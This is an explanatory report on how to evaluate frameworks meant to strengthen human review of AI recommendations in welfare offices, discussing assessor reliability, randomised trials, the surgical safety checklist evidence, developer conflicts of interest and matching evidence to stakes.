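Scores that depend on how reviewers feel may be unreliable. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people write short programs with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a fault without any warning sign. Participants missed the fault in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. People gave higher ratings on tasks where they had checked more than usual, but those who gave higher ratings overall had not checked more than others. If this applies to benefits officers,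 asking them how thorough they are might help an office notice a change in how thoroughly one officer checks, but would be a poor way to compare offices.

In the same study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This supports using time as a simple alternative measure to compare with the score, although participants presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the fault.

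Poor agreement between assessors makes it harder to detect that an authority score predicts catch rates. Suppose the true correlation between authority and catch rates is 0.5, the score has a reliability of 0.67 and the measured catch rates have a reliability of 0.7. Researchers can then expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.67 × 0.7), or about 0.34. They would need about 65 offices for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 29 if both measurements were perfectly reliable.

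### Does adopting the framework change anything?

A score could predict catch rates well without showing offices how to improve them. Well-managed offices might score highly and catch many errors because they have good managers. If a badly managed office then copied their documents and training, its score would rise, but its officers might catch no more errors than before. To find out whether adopting the framework helps, researchers need to decide at random which offices adopt it and when.

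Evaluators should randomise whole offices, not individual officers, because officers in one office share a supervisor and talk to each other. In a cluster-randomised trial, half of the offices might adopt the framework now while the other half carry on as usual for two years. In a stepped-wedge trial, every office starts without the framework and a few more adopt it at each step, in random order, until all of them have it. This design is often easier to accept because no office misses out permanently. It also lets evaluators compare each office with its own past and with other offices at the same time.

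Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish their main outcome and how they will analyse it. If they instead measured fourteen unrelated outcomes and reported whichever improved, they would have about a 51% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the framework did nothing. The share of claims that the office decides wrongly would be a good main outcome. The authority score should not be the main outcome, because an office can raise its score by learning what assessors look for.

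Independent evaluators should make their own decisions on a random sample of claims, without knowing which offices have adopted the framework. They should also analyze every office as part of its assigned group, even if it barely used the framework, because otherwise the trial would compare enthusiastic offices with ordinary ones.

Such a trial would be large. Suppose the framework cuts wrong decisions from 5% to 3%, evaluators check 200 claims per office, and results from the same office have a correlation of 0.02. The trial would need about 76 offices, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As in a seeded-error test, adding offices helps more than checking more claims in each one.

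Follow-up matters because some effects take time to appear, including the loss of skill that Gaube and colleagues warn of when people rely on AI. A framework might make officers more careful in its first three months, with the effect fading by the second year. Or it might slow the loss of skill, a benefit that would show only later. The evaluators could measure results after three, 12 and 24 months, and each time ask officers to decide some claims without the AI. Studies of this length are unusual. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, which reports a three-month study, notes that earlier research typically consisted of short laboratory studies.

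A stepped-wedge trial is less suited to detecting slow effects, because the last offices to adopt the framework use it only briefly and no office is without it at the end. If skill loss is the main concern, keeping half the offices without the framework for the full two years, as a comparison group, would be better.

Comparing errors before and after adoption, as many organisations will prefer to do, does not by itself show that the framework caused any change. The supplier may have released a better model in the meantime, or the office may have started receiving simpler claims. An office that adopts a framework after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway. Staff may also be more careful for a while because they know somebody is watching.

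### The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. The teams pause at three points in an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Hospitals in many countries soon adopted the checklist.

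The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had designed the checklist themselves. They also told each hospital about weaknesses they had found in its existing practice before it started using the checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from that advice. Every hospital had a local investigator leading the project and management support, which an ordinary hospital might not have.

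Ontario soon provided a test under ordinary conditions when its health ministry required hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

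The checklist may still have had a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a fall as large as the one in 2009 is unlikely. The Ontario study also compared results before and after adoption without a control group. But surgical outcomes tend to improve over time, so this design should have made the checklist look better than it was.

The two sides debated this in 2019 in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who both worked on the 2009 study, objected that most of the Ontario operations were low-risk outpatient procedures and that the analysis came too soon after adoption. But deaths among Ontario's inpatients did not fall significantly either (1.71% to 1.58%), and longer study periods gave similar results. Haynes and Gawande argued more convincingly that the checklist needs proper support.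 In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, and did not fall in the others.

David Urbach and Justin Dimick responded to this kind of evidence by arguing that hospitals which complete such a programme differ from the rest in other ways, and that deaths did not fall in South Carolina as a whole. Scotland's national results were more encouraging. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a later review, gives the fall in deaths there as 36.6%, while Haynes and Gawande put it at 39%. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the checklist may explain only part of the fall.

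Part of the dispute is about whether teams really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubts such reports. Later evidence from Denmark suggests that these doubts are reasonable. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared medical records with video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room. According to the records, staff completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed them completing only 47%. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so staff may have checked a few others silently.

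Looking only at cases where staff used the checklist properly does not solve the problem. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where the odds of death were 77% lower than before among patients whose teams completed the checklist, but 57% higher among those whose teams skipped it. Skipping a checklist is unlikely to be that dangerous, and teams may well have skipped it most often in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

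*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Norway that partly avoided these problems. The researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, three to four weeks apart. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the second figure covers only operations in which teams used all three parts of the checklist. Across all operations after the checklist was introduced, the fall was 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4, which is still large. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though five specialties is a very small number to randomise and the trial lasted only ten months.

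An authority framework could easily repeat the checklist's history. A few committed offices might adopt it with help from its designers and make far fewer mistakes. A government might then require it everywhere, and most offices would report full compliance. If their officers still had only ninety seconds to decide each claim, the number of wrong refusals might hardly change.

### What each kind of evidence permits

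The table gives the strongest claim that a framework's developers could reasonably make with each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Strongest reasonable claim |
|---|---|
| Clear definitions based on theory and practitioners' experience | It offers a vocabulary for discussing authority |
| Experts and reviewers judge that nothing important is missing | It covers what informed people think authority requires |
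| Independent assessors give the same offices similar scores | Trained assessors can apply it consistently |
| Scores differ from workload, trust and job control, and change when authority changes | It measures authority, not just working conditions |
| Scores predict catch rates in offices that had no part in its development | It helps identify offices where reviewers are likely to miss errors |
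| A good seeded-error result in one office | Reviewers in this office catch errors of this kind |
| A randomised trial finds fewer wrong decisions | Adopting it reduces wrong decisions in this setting |
| A randomised trial finds less harm to the people affected | Adopting it reduces harm in this setting |

The Human Authority Index currently supports only the first claim. The last two claims differ because a framework could prevent many trivial mistakes but not the few that leave claimants unable to pay their rent.

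### Developers who sell what they evaluate

Developers usually run the first studies of a framework because nobody else knows it well enough. This is reasonable, but their interests can affect which outcomes they choose and whether they publish a disappointing result. A consultancy that scores a client, advises it and then scores it again has an interest in a higher second score. In the checklist debate, Gawande declared royalties from his writing on improving healthcare, including through checklists. This is useful for readers to know, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

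A developer can reduce the problem by publishing the analysis plan in advance and giving an outside team the data and the right to publish whatever it finds. Buyers could also ask how many offices tried the framework and dropped it, since such offices rarely appear in a developer's case studies.

### New sectors and new models

Good results in welfare offices might not apply to hospitals, but researchers would not have to repeat all the validation work. They could start by asking the hospital's reviewers about coverage and checking whether scores still predict catch rates. If either result were poor, the earlier trial would be a weak basis for adopting the framework there.

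New AI models are harder to handle, because a supplier may replace the model several times during a two-year trial. If all the offices switch at once, the comparison between those with and without the framework remains fair, but it averages the framework's effect over several models. The benefit may also shrink as the AI improves. Suppose the framework raises the share of AI errors caught from 50% to 80%. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims, the framework prevents 15 wrong decisions. If the AI makes only five, the framework prevents one or two, and the extra review time may no longer be worthwhile.

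The frameworks also change. Chirgwin plans further versions of the index, and its weights already vary between assessments, so evidence about one version and set of weights is only indirect evidence about another.

### When a full trial is too slow or too costly

Full trials take a lot of work. In the example with 76 offices, evaluators would have to decide about 15,200 claims again, which would take around 5,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The office might be using a very different system by the time the results arrived, and somebody has to decide how officers should review claims in the meantime.

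An organisation can reasonably let the stakes determine how much evidence it needs before it relies on a framework. An office that only discusses the index's fourteen questions at a staff meeting is using the index without relying on it, and little harm will follow if some of the questions turn out to be irrelevant. The office relies on the index if it uses a high score as a reason to give the AI more claims or to stop checking decisions in other ways.

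For a system that sorts incoming letters, where staff can quickly correct a mistake, a useful vocabulary and occasional checks may be enough. If a system recommends small payments that the office can later adjust, the office should want evidence that assessors agree and a seeded-error test of its own officers. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits calls for much more caution. Even if the authority score is high, the office should keep its other safeguards, such as a second review of refusals and prompt appeals, until a trial shows that the framework reduces wrong refusals.

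Large organisations can often run a trial at little extra cost, because they seldom introduce anything everywhere at once. If a welfare agency plans to adopt a framework in ten offices every three months, it can randomise the order of the offices and have evaluators check a sample of claims throughout the rollout. It should also decide in advance what result would make it pause the rollout, such as a clear rise in wrongly refused claims in the first 20 offices.

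This won't work for disasters so rare that even a large trial would probably contain none. Organisations facing such risks have to rely on simulations and evidence about less serious failures, so they should claim only that reviewers handled those cases well.
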